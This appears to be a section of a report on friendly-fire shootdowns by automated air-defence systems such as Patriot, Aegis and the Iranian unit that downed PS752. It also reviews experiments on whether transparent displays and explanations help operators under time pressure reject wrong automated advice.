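After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a further check before it fired again. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they had units put their launchers on standby. The system stayed in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. This added a human decision without changing the software, but it also meant that switching a launcher to "ready", which sounds like a preparatory step, now acted as the command to fire.

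On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false track on Patriot's radar, and the system reported it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who was coordinating several batteries, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director only meant to prepare for an engagement, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor flew toward the false track, switched on its own seeker, found an F/A-18 nearby and killed its pilot.

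The tactical director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, he did not need a wider picture or a better classifier. A warning such as "AUTO: ready launchers will fire" could have shown him what his order would do, and he could have read its five words in under two seconds. This is only level 1 transparency in the scheme of Chen and colleagues, and it is close to the Pentagon's example of an understandable interface.

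A mode warning might not have saved the aircraft, because the director would still have believed that a ballistic missile was coming and might have released the launchers deliberately. But it would at least have given him the second look that the standby arrangement was supposed to provide. Patriot later gained a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It is better than the standby arrangement because its name matches what it does. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes it as a step back from fully automated operation.

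An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, which it believed he had enough evidence to do. Hawley considers this an obvious case of hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew, whose screen had shown the target as a missile, knew for certain they had engaged an F/A-18.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, responded by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get that approval, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Patriot units fired no more missiles in that campaign, and fortunately no more ballistic missiles came.

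### What the Army already knew

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory to explain how his branch had reached this point. His email described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley led the study, and his team read the classified inquiry documents, interviewed people who knew the system, and watched crews train on it and operate it.

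Before the war, a series of the Army's operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated logic could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Engineers did not fully correct the fault in software upgrades, and the findings did not reach operator training, battle-command practices or the written procedures that units followed. Crews therefore went to war believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

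Hawley is less sure whether anyone had warned users. He writes that users either did not hear about the problems or took little effective action when they did, but he does not establish which was more common. A better manual could have helped units that had not been told about the problems, but not those that had heard and carried on anyway.

The findings led to no action partly because developers and testers expected operators to compensate for the known weakness in classification, but never tested whether they could. To compensate, the crew would have needed to know which tracks to doubt and have time to examine them. Hawley found that evaluators often dismissed such human problems as training issues for somebody to fix later, and that usually nobody did. Testers also relied heavily on questionnaires, which are a weak way to find this kind of gap because operators cannot report that they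 lack information they don't know exists.

In 1992, Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automating air defence. After the 2003 shootdowns, a technical specialist on the Army's investigation told him that it "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. That is generous, because the paper dealt with general human problems and Hawley could hardly have foreseen a false track from radar interference. Still, some of the relevant knowledge was more than a decade old by 2003.

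Information still flowed poorly after the two shootdowns. In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software designed partly to correct the problems seen in Iraq. Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. By then the Army also had a laboratory study explaining the shootdowns. The request to release the software nevertheless described the system as sound and mostly left out the human problems, which a crew would most need to know about.

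### A correct display that the crew misread

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship had Aegis, the Navy's automated system for tracking and engaging aircraft and missiles. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, recovered the ship's data and found that Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner was climbing and its transponder was sending a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship and had sent a military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters.

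The captain had a little under four minutes after he learned of the possible threat. The large tactical screens did not show altitude beside each aircraft, so an operator had to read the figures from a small separate display and work out from successive readings whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. A sailor also looked through a schedule of commercial flights but did not find flight 655, which had taken off almost half an hour late. This was a rare attempt to use a document during an engagement. It failed, even though the schedule was relevant and on board, because matching a late departure to a moving track took more care than the sailor could give it.

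More information would probably not have helped the crew of the Vincennes, since the ship already had the decisive facts. A simple arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have helped, but the crew's expectations would still have been a problem, because they believed they were under attack and interpreted the numbers to fit that belief. Hawley notes that human-factors specialists discussed the shootdown widely, yet he found no mention of it in Patriot's human-factors assessments, even though Patriot had much in common with the ship's system.

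### A radar display turned by 107 degrees

On 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had launched missiles at American positions in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020), the unit had moved and its crew had failed to realign the system with north, so bearings on the operator's display were off by 107 degrees. The airliner was approaching from the southeast, where the international airport is, at a bearing of 143 degrees. The display showed it at 250 degrees, as if it were flying toward Tehran from the southwest.

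He detected it at 02:43:56 UTC and tried to report it to the coordination centre 25 seconds later, but the message did not get through. Under the procedures, he was not allowed to fire unless he reached the centre and received an order. He fired 20 seconds after trying to report, and fired a second missile 30 seconds after the first. The first launch came 45 seconds after detection, though the investigators allow a three-second tolerance for each time.

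Iran's military had cleared the flight before it started its engines, and air traffic control was receiving its transponder signals normally. Both facts would have helped the operator. *Command and Control Failures*, a chapter of Canada's investigation, notes that an Iranian coordination centre had access to civilian radar and flight information, but that Iran has not shown whether anyone sent this information to the missile unit.

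The Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021) accepts that the misalignment was likely, but concludes that it should not have caused the shootdown by itself. The unit had been operating for six hours, and four airliners had left the same airport shortly before flight 752. The unit or its commanders could have found an error of more than 90 degrees by comparing any of those airliners with its reported position. The full text of the Canadian analysis, *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, concludes that the error "should have been obvious" to the unit's immediate command. It also argues that a system of this type, used properly, should let an operator tell a large airliner from a cruise missile.

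Neither account is neutral, since Iran was investigating its own armed forces and placed most of the blame on one operator, while Canada had lost many citizens and residents. Canada also had no access to the crash site or witnesses. But the accounts agree on the points that matter most here. Canada considers the misalignment likely and found nothing to contradict Iran's claim that the operator fired without approval. An alignment warning before the flight took off would probably have prevented the shootdown. During the 45 seconds, the operator did not need an explanation to avoid the mistake, because the rules already required him to hold fire when he lacked information.

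### Friendly jets marked "unknown"

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The other passed about 100 feet from a second jet, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Gettysburg's crew had mistaken both aircraft for Houthi anti-ship cruise missiles.

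The identification friend or foe (IFF) system on USS Gettysburg had been failing on and off for some time before the ship shot down a Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation's list of symptoms, which includes out-of-date IFF information and IFF replies that the ship's systems did not match to radar tracks. The crew did not properly report these faults up the chain of command, and when the ship fired, the sailors on duty did not know that IFF was out. Link 16, the data network that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been down for about three hours that evening. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

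A missing IFF reply means very little if IFF is broken. A crew that does not know it is broken will treat the missing reply as evidence that the aircraft is hostile. That is worse than having no IFF, because a crew without IFF would at least look for another way to identify the aircraft.

Several other sources of information failed at about the same time. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and the radar on an airborne early-warning aircraft had malfunctioned. The watch was changing over in the combat information centre, where the crew runs the air battle. Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the night's strikes, and The Aviationist quotes the finding that its watch team did not understand when aircraft would leave and return. Observers on the ship believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed, though the carrier's staff were in a position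 to know that some had not. A message that jets were still returning would have taken a few seconds to read and could have changed how the crew interpreted every unknown track.

A Navy officer told TWZ and other reporters that the software fault behind Gettysburg's IFF problem affected ships "across the board". The Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the press summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command, mentions none of this. It lists only poor integrated training, cohesion and "forceful backup" (subordinates speaking up firmly). Crews on other ships who read only that summary would not learn about the fault they most needed to know about.

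After the ship fired its first missile, someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The ship fired a second missile within about a minute of the first. The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire or break off the engagement for almost five minutes, according to the finding quoted by Air Force Times, and by then the outcome of both shots was settled.

Friendly fire also occurred in the 2026 Iran war. Kuwaiti forces shot down an American jet, according to CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* (2026). US Central Command said an F-16 went down on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (CBS News, *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). No inquiry into either incident appears to be public yet, so it is too early to judge what the people who fired knew.

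### Four kinds of failure

| Engagement | Time | Fact that could have helped | Who or what had it | Main types of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | about 1 minute to decide | friendly aircraft can briefly resemble missiles, and a pair is returning | Army testers; other coalition units | information never passed on; missing wider picture |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Hawley gives no figure | a ready launcher will fire by itself | the batteries | hidden system state; misleading display |
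| Iran Air 655, 1988 | just under 4 minutes | the aircraft is climbing | the ship's own Aegis system | misleading display |
| Flight 752, 2020 | 45 seconds from detection to launch | the display is 107 degrees out, and an airliner has just taken off | nobody had noticed the error; the coordination centre had the flight data | hidden system state; missing wider picture |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | two launches within about a minute | IFF is not working, and jets are still returning | sailors who had seen the faults; the carrier | all except misleading display |

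Each crew in the table could have read the relevant fact in the third column in a few seconds, so reading speed did not stop them from learning it. But it is only clear in hindsight which facts they needed. Before an engagement, a crew might need any of several hundred equally short facts, and a display that listed them all would be as useless as a manual. Someone has to choose which facts matter for that engagement, and the choice has to change when a radio fails or a jet takes off late.

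Failure to pass on information is the easiest of these problems to fix without changing the weapon. The Army had months or years to tell Patriot crews that the system could misclassify aircraft. Gettysburg's outgoing watch could have told the incoming watch about the IFF faults in less than a minute at handover.

A display can show hidden system state, such as a mode or a broken component, in a word or two. But it can only show faults that the machine detects. If a launcher's north reference is wrong, its status panel may show no fault. Finding that error requires a comparison with something outside the launcher, such as an airliner whose position air traffic control already knows.

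A display can mislead by showing false data, as with the nonexistent missile in the F/A-18 case, or by showing correct data in an awkward form, as on the Vincennes. Redesigning the screen helps with the second problem but much less with the first, because the screen may show a false track just as clearly as a real one.

Explanations are least useful when the crew lacks the wider picture. If Patriot had perfectly explained why it classified the Tornado as a missile, the explanation would have been "fast, descending toward you, no friendly reply". All of that was true, and it would have made the missile label more convincing. It could have raised doubts only in someone who already knew that a returning jet with a broken IFF would look the same. A list of the evidence the software used would not have included the flight plan, because the software never received it.

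### Were trust and training the real problem?

The Gettysburg investigators put much less weight on missing information. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that they found watchstanders across the carrier group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that crew members had also relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

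The other cases support this view well. The Vincennes had the correct altitude data on board, and the Iranian operator broke a rule against firing. The same information gaps had also existed for some time without causing a shootdown. Gettysburg had operated with faulty IFF before that night, and four airliners had passed safely while the Iranian launcher was probably already misaligned. Missing information made these mistakes possible, but something else must have led the crews to fire.

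Hawley blames much of what went wrong with Patriot on culture and training. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust "the system without question". The Army's board criticised training that consisted of "rote drills", and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to "such a limited standard". Units also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its operators are formally allowed to do.

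But trust is hard to separate from information in the Patriot cases. The crews trusted the system partly because nobody had given them the test results. Anyone who has heard only about a weapon's successes will trust it too much, which is fairly reasonable given the evidence they have. Hawley makes a similar point in Armed Forces Journal, writing that the crews did what they had been trained to do. Training was also the main way the test findings could have reached them, so failing to pass on the findings was itself a training failure.

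The Gettysburg finding describes what people across the whole carrier group knew. Those who knew that the jets were still returning may have been on a different ship from the person deciding whether to fire. Information spread over several ships is sufficient only if someone brings it together in time. However, the investigators also judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available to him, and they had evidence that the public version of their report omits.

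Patriot's later history suggests that informing crews is not enough. Hawley reports that after 2003 the Army accepted that the system could be wrong and began teaching operators to question its classifications. But similar mistakes kept appearing in tests of new software, especially when crews met situations they had not trained for.

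## Do explanations improve decisions made under time pressure?

Explanations usually help people accept good advice but rarely help them reject bad advice. In the experiment that most directly tests explanations under time pressure, they did not undo the harm done by hurrying. This evidence comes from laboratories, where psychologists give many people the same decisions, vary how much the screen explains and how long people have, and count the mistakes. Investigators of a real shootdown can work out what the crew saw, but they cannot rerun the engagement with a better display to find out whether the crew would have held fire.

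### How researchers score advice-taking

A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of mistake people are making, so researchers report both the hit rate (how often people accept correct advice) and the correct rejection rate (how often they refuse wrong advice). Suppose that classification software is right 75 percent of the time. With a sparse display, its operators accept 80 percent of the correct advice and refuse 60 percent of the wrong advice. A more transparent display raises these figures to 90 and 62 percent.

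| Out of 100 recommendations | Sparse display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 60 | 67.5 |
| Right advice refused | 15 | 7.5 |
| Wrong advice refused | 15 | 15.5 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 9.5 |
| **Correct decisions** | **75** | **83** |

Overall accuracy rises from 75 percent, the same as approving everything unread would have scored, to 83 percent. However, the operators still accept 38 percent of the wrong advice.

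Two further measures come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell right advice from wrong from how inclined they are to say yes:

**sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)**

**bias (c) = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(share of wrong advice accepted)]**

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Someone who cannot tell right advice from wrong has a sensitivity of zero, however much advice they accept. A negative bias means they lean towards accepting advice.

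In the example, sensitivity rises from 1.09 to 1.59 and bias moves from −0.29 to −0.49. The operators judge the advice better, but they are also more inclined to accept it, which cancels most of the safety benefit. If sensitivity had risen to 1.59 and bias had stayed at −0.29, they would have refused 69 percent of the wrong advice instead of 62 percent, and accepted 86 percent of the right advice instead of 90 percent.

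Rejecting correct advice may let a missile hit the ship, while accepting wrong advice may kill a friendly pilot. Which mistake is worse depends on the weapon, but most experiments count them equally.

### Twelve seconds to decide

Several of the most useful experiments come from a group at the University of Western Australia, which consulted Australian defence scientists about its displays. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot it, and the importance of each score changes from mission to mission. Rain, traffic and other conditions along a vehicle's route alter its scores. Software called the Recommender calculates which vehicle to propose, but it sometimes misses a condition or gets its effect wrong. The participant accepts the proposal or picks the other vehicle.

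The sparse display shows only how heavily the Recommender weighted each score. The transparent display adds bar charts of the adjusted scores, with an icon for each condition factored into them. If the Recommender did not account for rain, the rain icon appears on the map but not in the chart, so a participant who compares the two carefully can catch the error. Most weapons could not provide an explanation this helpful.

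Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* (2024), gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. With 12 seconds, participants used the automated advice less accurately and felt a heavier workload. A transparent display improved accuracy and trust but did not reduce the harm from the shorter limit. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), participants under time pressure detected fewer of the software's errors.

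The better display still seems to help operators who are short of time, by about as much as it helps those who are not. If it raised accuracy by five points and the shorter time limit lowered it by five, a hurried operator with the better display would do about as well as an unhurried operator with the worse one. A navy should therefore still want the better display, but the display doesn't justify giving crews less time.

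A 12-second limit is realistic for a ship under attack, since the captain of USS Mason had 9 to 15 seconds to respond to a ballistic missile. It is also fairly tight for this task. In a later experiment by the same group with a 25-second limit, people took 11 or 12 seconds on average to reach a correct decision, so many would have run out of time at 12 seconds.

The evidence for shorter times comes from simpler tasks without explanations. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieger and Manzey in which people screened luggage X-rays in either 9 or 4.5 seconds. People performed worse with less time whether or not they had automated help, and they agreed with many wrong recommendations. In a similar experiment, reported in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 percent under low time pressure to 83.7 percent under high pressure, mainly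 because people missed more of the items they were looking for. They were slightly less accurate with an automated aid (86.3 percent) than without it (88.3 percent).

### Why bad advice still gets accepted

In the Australian group's later work, the benefit of transparency came from a higher hit rate. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested 131 students on 200 missions each, with advice that was right 75 percent of the time. The transparent display raised the hit rate from about 86 to 91 percent, while the correct rejection rate was essentially unchanged, going from 72 to 73 percent.

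These rates imply that overall accuracy rose by about four percentage points, to between 86 and 87 percent. But the students had chosen correctly about 83 percent of the time during training, when they had no advice. Their accuracy with advice and the sparse display was therefore about the same as in training, even though they had more practice by then.

The students seem to have missed the errors because a clear chart made the advice look sound and many saw no need to check it, not because they lacked time. With the transparent display, they made their correct decisions about a second faster than with the sparse one, in less than 11 of the 25 seconds available. Most of them probably had time to compare the chart with the map. They also reported less workload and more trust with the transparent display.

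Half of the students also saw a label saying that the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in its proposal, which they knew meant 90 or 60 percent. The labels were perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matched how often the advice was right. These were close to the best conditions for confidence labels, yet the labels had no overall effect on any outcome.

The students paid attention to the labels. They refused 74 percent of the wrong advice when it was labelled "somewhat" confident, but only 64 percent when it was labelled "highly" confident. They also accepted more of the right advice with the "highly" label (91 percent, against 87), so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. This is worrying for weapons, where the most dangerous output is one that is wrong and confident. A Patriot crew that saw the Tornado's classification labelled "highly confident"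 would probably have been even less likely to question it.

The same pattern holds across the group's work. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six experiments with the vehicle task. On average, transparent displays improved the hit rate and sensitivity, lowered workload and raised trust. They also made people more inclined to agree with the software and did not improve the correct rejection rate.

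Expectations may be part of the reason. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants learned before each set of missions how reliable the advice would be. According to the summary in the 2024 paper by Tatasciore and colleagues, greater transparency helped people reject wrong advice when they expected low reliability, but did not remove their tendency to accept it when they expected high reliability. An explanation seems to help most when people already have a reason to read it critically. Crews of a weapon with a good record have less reason to do so, which is another argument for telling them about its known failures.

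Transparency can also make people worse at catching errors. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people correctly rejected bad advice less often when the display was more transparent. They became more inclined to agree and less able to tell good advice from bad (lower sensitivity).

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay to check the software's advice with a calculator. With a more transparent display, they checked less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. The results suggest that people can treat an explanation as an independent check when it isn't one, much as the Patriot crew did with its repeated IFF query.

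### When an explanation changes a correct answer

In the vehicle task, the advice is on the screen from the start, so it is hard to know what people would have decided without it. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, recorded people's answers before and after they used an explanation. The 57 participants, all with some experience of AI, reviewed 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. Software had classified 14 of the alerts correctly and six wrongly.

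One group had only the software's verdict. A second could also consult a dashboard of charts, and a third could ask a chatbot about the same evidence. Accuracy was 62 percent without explanations, 74 percent with the dashboard and 71 percent with the chatbot. Explanations improved accuracy, although accepting every verdict would have been 70 percent accurate.

Explanations made participants do worse when they were right at first and the software was wrong. People kept their correct answer 57 percent of the time without an explanation, 29 percent with the dashboard, and only 11 percent with the chatbot. These percentages are rough because individuals varied a lot and the software gave only six wrong verdicts, but the drop is large.

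The participants were auditing past incidents without the pressure of an engagement, but the result is still a warning to anyone planning to put a chatbot in a command post. They rated the chatbot slightly more useful than the dashboard and trusted it slightly more, so anyone choosing an interface from user ratings would have picked the one that made users most likely to abandon a correct answer.

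### Can a different display make people look harder?

People who skim explanations that are always on the screen might read them more carefully if they had asked for them. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students, using advice that was right 80 percent of the time. Participants could choose the transparent display for each mission without penalty. They chose it on only 39 percent of missions in the first experiment and 43 percent in the second, and between a sixth and a quarter of them never chose it. Decisions were no more accurate when participants chose the display than when the experimenters fixed it.

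In the first experiment, people asked for more information on missions they thought were difficult. They did not ask for it significantly more often on missions marked as high risk, where a mistake cost them more of their bonus. This is a serious drawback for a weapon, because a friendly aircraft that looks just like an incoming missile does not seem difficult to the crew. They would probably not open an optional explanation when they most needed it.

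Practice made more difference than choice. In the second experiment, the transparent display had no advantage in the first 50 missions. In the last 50, among people with a fixed display, those with the transparent version judged the advice better and made correct decisions faster. Operators may therefore need many practice engagements before an explanation helps them, and a software update that rearranges the screen could set them back.

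A more radical option is to show the software's analysis without its recommendation, so that operators cannot simply agree with it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, compared displays with and without recommendations, using 142 students who had up to 60 seconds per mission. The students chose the right vehicle 85 percent of the time without recommendations and 89 percent with them. They were slightly better at noticing faulty information without recommendations (94 percent, against 93). The extra analysis improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it. On this evidence, removing the recommendation worsens operators' choices more than it improves their detection of faulty information.

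The experiment also showed that a partial explanation can take longer to use than a full one. Averaged over missions with and without recommendations, correct decisions took 14.2 seconds with no extra information, 19.9 seconds when a chart showed only the software's final scores, and 15.7 seconds when the chart also showed how the software had reached them. The researchers attribute the fuller chart's advantage over the partial one to its simple icons. People who saw only the final scores may have spent the extra time working out where those scores came from.

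Chen and colleagues suggested that designers could leave out the system's reasoning when time is short. These figures support leaving it out only if the explanation would otherwise be long or badly designed. A well-drawn explanation added about a second and a half, while an incomplete one added nearly six seconds, almost half of a 12-second decision.

Reminding people to be careful does not seem to work well either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust in the software was miscalibrated were told to take their time and check the display carefully, but this did not improve their accuracy. The advice would also be impractical in combat for an operator with 12 seconds.

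### Answering first, then seeing the advice

Having people commit to an answer before they see the machine's proposal makes them less dependent on bad advice. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested this with logic puzzles in which people prescribed medicine to imaginary aliens. The software proposed the best medicine 60 percent of the time, a second-best one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, and gave a short reason for each proposal.

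In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts. In two of them, an on-screen countdown showed a recommended limit of 60 seconds per puzzle. In the results below, a second-best medicine earns half marks, and "bad advice" covers both second-best and wrong proposals.

| Condition | Score | Time per puzzle | Bad advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No countdown, no advice | 58% | 63 s | – |
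| No countdown, advice at the start | 74% | 48 s | 51% |
| No countdown, advice after a first answer | 75% | 65 s | 37% |
| Countdown, no advice | 59% | 41 s | – |
| Countdown, advice at the start | 72% | 39 s | 56% |
| Countdown, advice after a first answer | 75% | 56 s | 42% |

With the countdown running, people who answered before seeing the advice followed 42 percent of the bad advice, compared with 56 percent for people who saw the advice at the start. Answering first took 17 more seconds per puzzle, so a destroyer captain with 15 seconds cannot use this method, but someone reviewing a planned strike could. The advice helped overall, because people without it scored much lower.

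The countdown did not significantly increase reliance on bad advice in this experiment, partly because people who had worked against the clock kept working fast after it was gone. Swaroop and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people had either a countdown throughout or none. This time, the countdown did make people follow more bad advice when they saw the advice at the start. If crews also carry haste from one situation to the next, drills that reward only speed could lead them to rush engagements in which they have several minutes. The Army trained its Patriot crews in much this way before 2003.

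In the second experiment, people under time pressure who saw the advice at the start were faster than those who answered before seeing it, and about as accurate. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice at the start gives the better tradeoff between accuracy and time. That is reasonable for puzzles, where all errors are equally serious, but it doesn't follow for weapons. The people who saw the advice first also followed more of the bad advice, and with a weapon that can mean firing at the wrong target.

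### Decisions about killing

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how people respond to advice they cannot check. In their first experiment, 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, each marked as containing enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether it contained enemies or allies. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

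When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement 58.3 percent of the time, although it had told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Before hearing from the robot, they were right in 72.1 percent of all trials. After it disagreed, they were right only 53.8 percent of the time, little better than chance. In a second experiment, with virtual robots, people also reversed most of their judgements when the robot disagreed.

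As Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge, this was a hard memory test and nothing like real targeting. The robot also gave an opinion without reasons, so the experiment does not show how an explanation would have changed the result. It does show that bad advice can sway people without a persuasive explanation. People who were already unsure were the most likely to change their answers. Those who did so had started out about 49 percent confident, compared with about 66 percent for those who kept their answers. A general warning that the software is fallible, which many manuals offer, is unlikely to protect an operator who has nothing to check the software's advice against.

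Unusually, Salatino and colleagues tested military personnel, 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. Participants had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to launch simulated drone attacks, with or without advice from an AI. The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the advice and so change their decisions, but the only effect on attack rates they report came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96 percent of cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of cases where it was clearly wrong, and 60 percent of moral dilemmas.

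This is mildly reassuring, but the average attack rate would also stay the same if advice led to some unjustified attacks and prevented a similar number of justified ones. The study did not test explanations. Participants felt slightly less responsible for their decisions when they had advice (69 against 75, on a scale from −100 to 100), and slightly less responsible with 4 seconds than with 15.

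### Do the results carry over to weapon crews?

The broadest survey of this research, by van de Merwe and colleagues, covered 17 experiments published up to January 2021. It found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, usually without adding workload. The benefits were clearest when people responded to a machine's proposals, which is roughly equivalent to approving attacks, or supervised a machine and could step in, which is roughly equivalent to vetoing them. When people only watched, the results were unclear.

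About half of the 17 experiments had a military setting. Twelve used students or other non-experts, four used experts, and the participants in the remaining one were not described. The experts were nuclear plant operators in one experiment, airline pilots in another and car drivers in the other two. None of the 17 is known to have tested a serving weapon crew with its own equipment.

The nuclear operators are probably the closest match, since they are licensed professionals who supervise complex automation through long quiet periods. Skraaning and Jamieson tested them in a full-scale plant simulator for *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019). According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators in the first two experiments responded faster, reported less workload and detected more problems when information about the automation appeared next to the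 equipment it controlled or was announced aloud.

The third experiment used a more independent system that ran much of the plant and showed its activities on separate screens. The benefits disappeared, and operators detected fewer problems and checked the system less often. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the extra screens drew attention away from the plant. This is a good reason for a weapon's display to show a warning beside the track it concerns. The altitude readings on USS Vincennes were also on a separate display, although they described the aircraft and not the automation.

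Professional operators would probably find errors more easily than students who learned the task an hour earlier. But training can also teach people not to look for them, as it did with Patriot crews. The Australian students had heard that the software made mistakes, whereas the Patriot crews believed that their system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. A real crew could therefore do better or worse than the students, perhaps depending mostly on what its instructors taught it.

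Combat tasks are also less clear-cut than the vehicle experiments, in which every mission had a correct answer and everything a participant needed to catch an error was on one screen. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider air picture, and more careful reading would not have supplied it. The 73 percent correct rejection rate in the 2024 experiment is therefore probably too optimistic for cases where the important fact is not on the operator's screen.

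The students were not under fire, and they had usually slept. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier research showing that stress from time pressure can narrow people's attention and reduce their vigilance and working memory. Combat crews also have other jobs to do while they judge a recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) note that transparency has not made up for the accuracy people lose when they do another task at the same time, just as it did not make up for the accuracy they lost when rushed.

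Individuals also differ. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) found that transparent displays helped only people who were good at controlling their attention. In both of Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, people who followed a lot of bad advice in the first half usually did so again in the second. An air-defence unit could therefore run trainees through simulated engagements that include some wrong classifications, and give more practice to those who approve everything.

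In the experiments, typically between 17 and 30 percent of the recommendations are wrong. Most militaries would accept far fewer errors from a fielded system, and the high rate probably makes students more suspicious than crews would be. But a crew's alarms can be wrong just as often, as 18 percent of Patriot's engagements were in 2003. A bigger difference is that the students met an error every few missions and learned after each mission whether the software had been right, whereas a Patriot crew might have only one real engagement in a whole war.

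How much a transparent display helps also depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a better system is right 95 percent of the time, and its operators accept and refuse advice at the rates in the invented example. In 1,000 recommendations, the transparent display would cut the number of right ones refused from 190 to 95, but the number of wrong ones accepted only from 20 to 19. This would be a big improvement for a ship defending itself against missiles, because each right recommendation refused could mean a hit. In a planned strike on a building, a reviewer who wrongly refuses a proposal can usually look at it again the next day, so the display would mostly prevent the less serious kind of mistake.

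## How far can an AI weapon's reasons be shown truthfully?

Engineers can list the criteria of a rule-based classifier, but they have to reconstruct a neural network's reasons afterwards. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches what actually drove the output. The charts in the Australian vehicle experiments were faithful because they showed the scores the Recommender had used. An operator cannot safely assume that a reconstruction of a neural network's reasons is faithful, however clear it looks on the screen.

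### Rules and networks

Many weapons in service follow rules. Wood (2024) writes in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that close-in guns identify threats mainly by speed and heading, and that anti-radiation missiles detect the radio signatures of radars and jammers. Suppose a rule labels a track a missile if it is faster than 250 metres per second, below 1,000 metres, heading for the ship and not answering IFF. The software can show all four conditions and whether the track meets each one. That explanation is faithful and complete because nothing else affected the label.

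A faithful list of a rule's criteria does not show that the rule is good. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad that a descending Tornado jet met them, and a faithful list would have confirmed the match. But anyone who read the list beforehand could have noticed how broad the criteria were.

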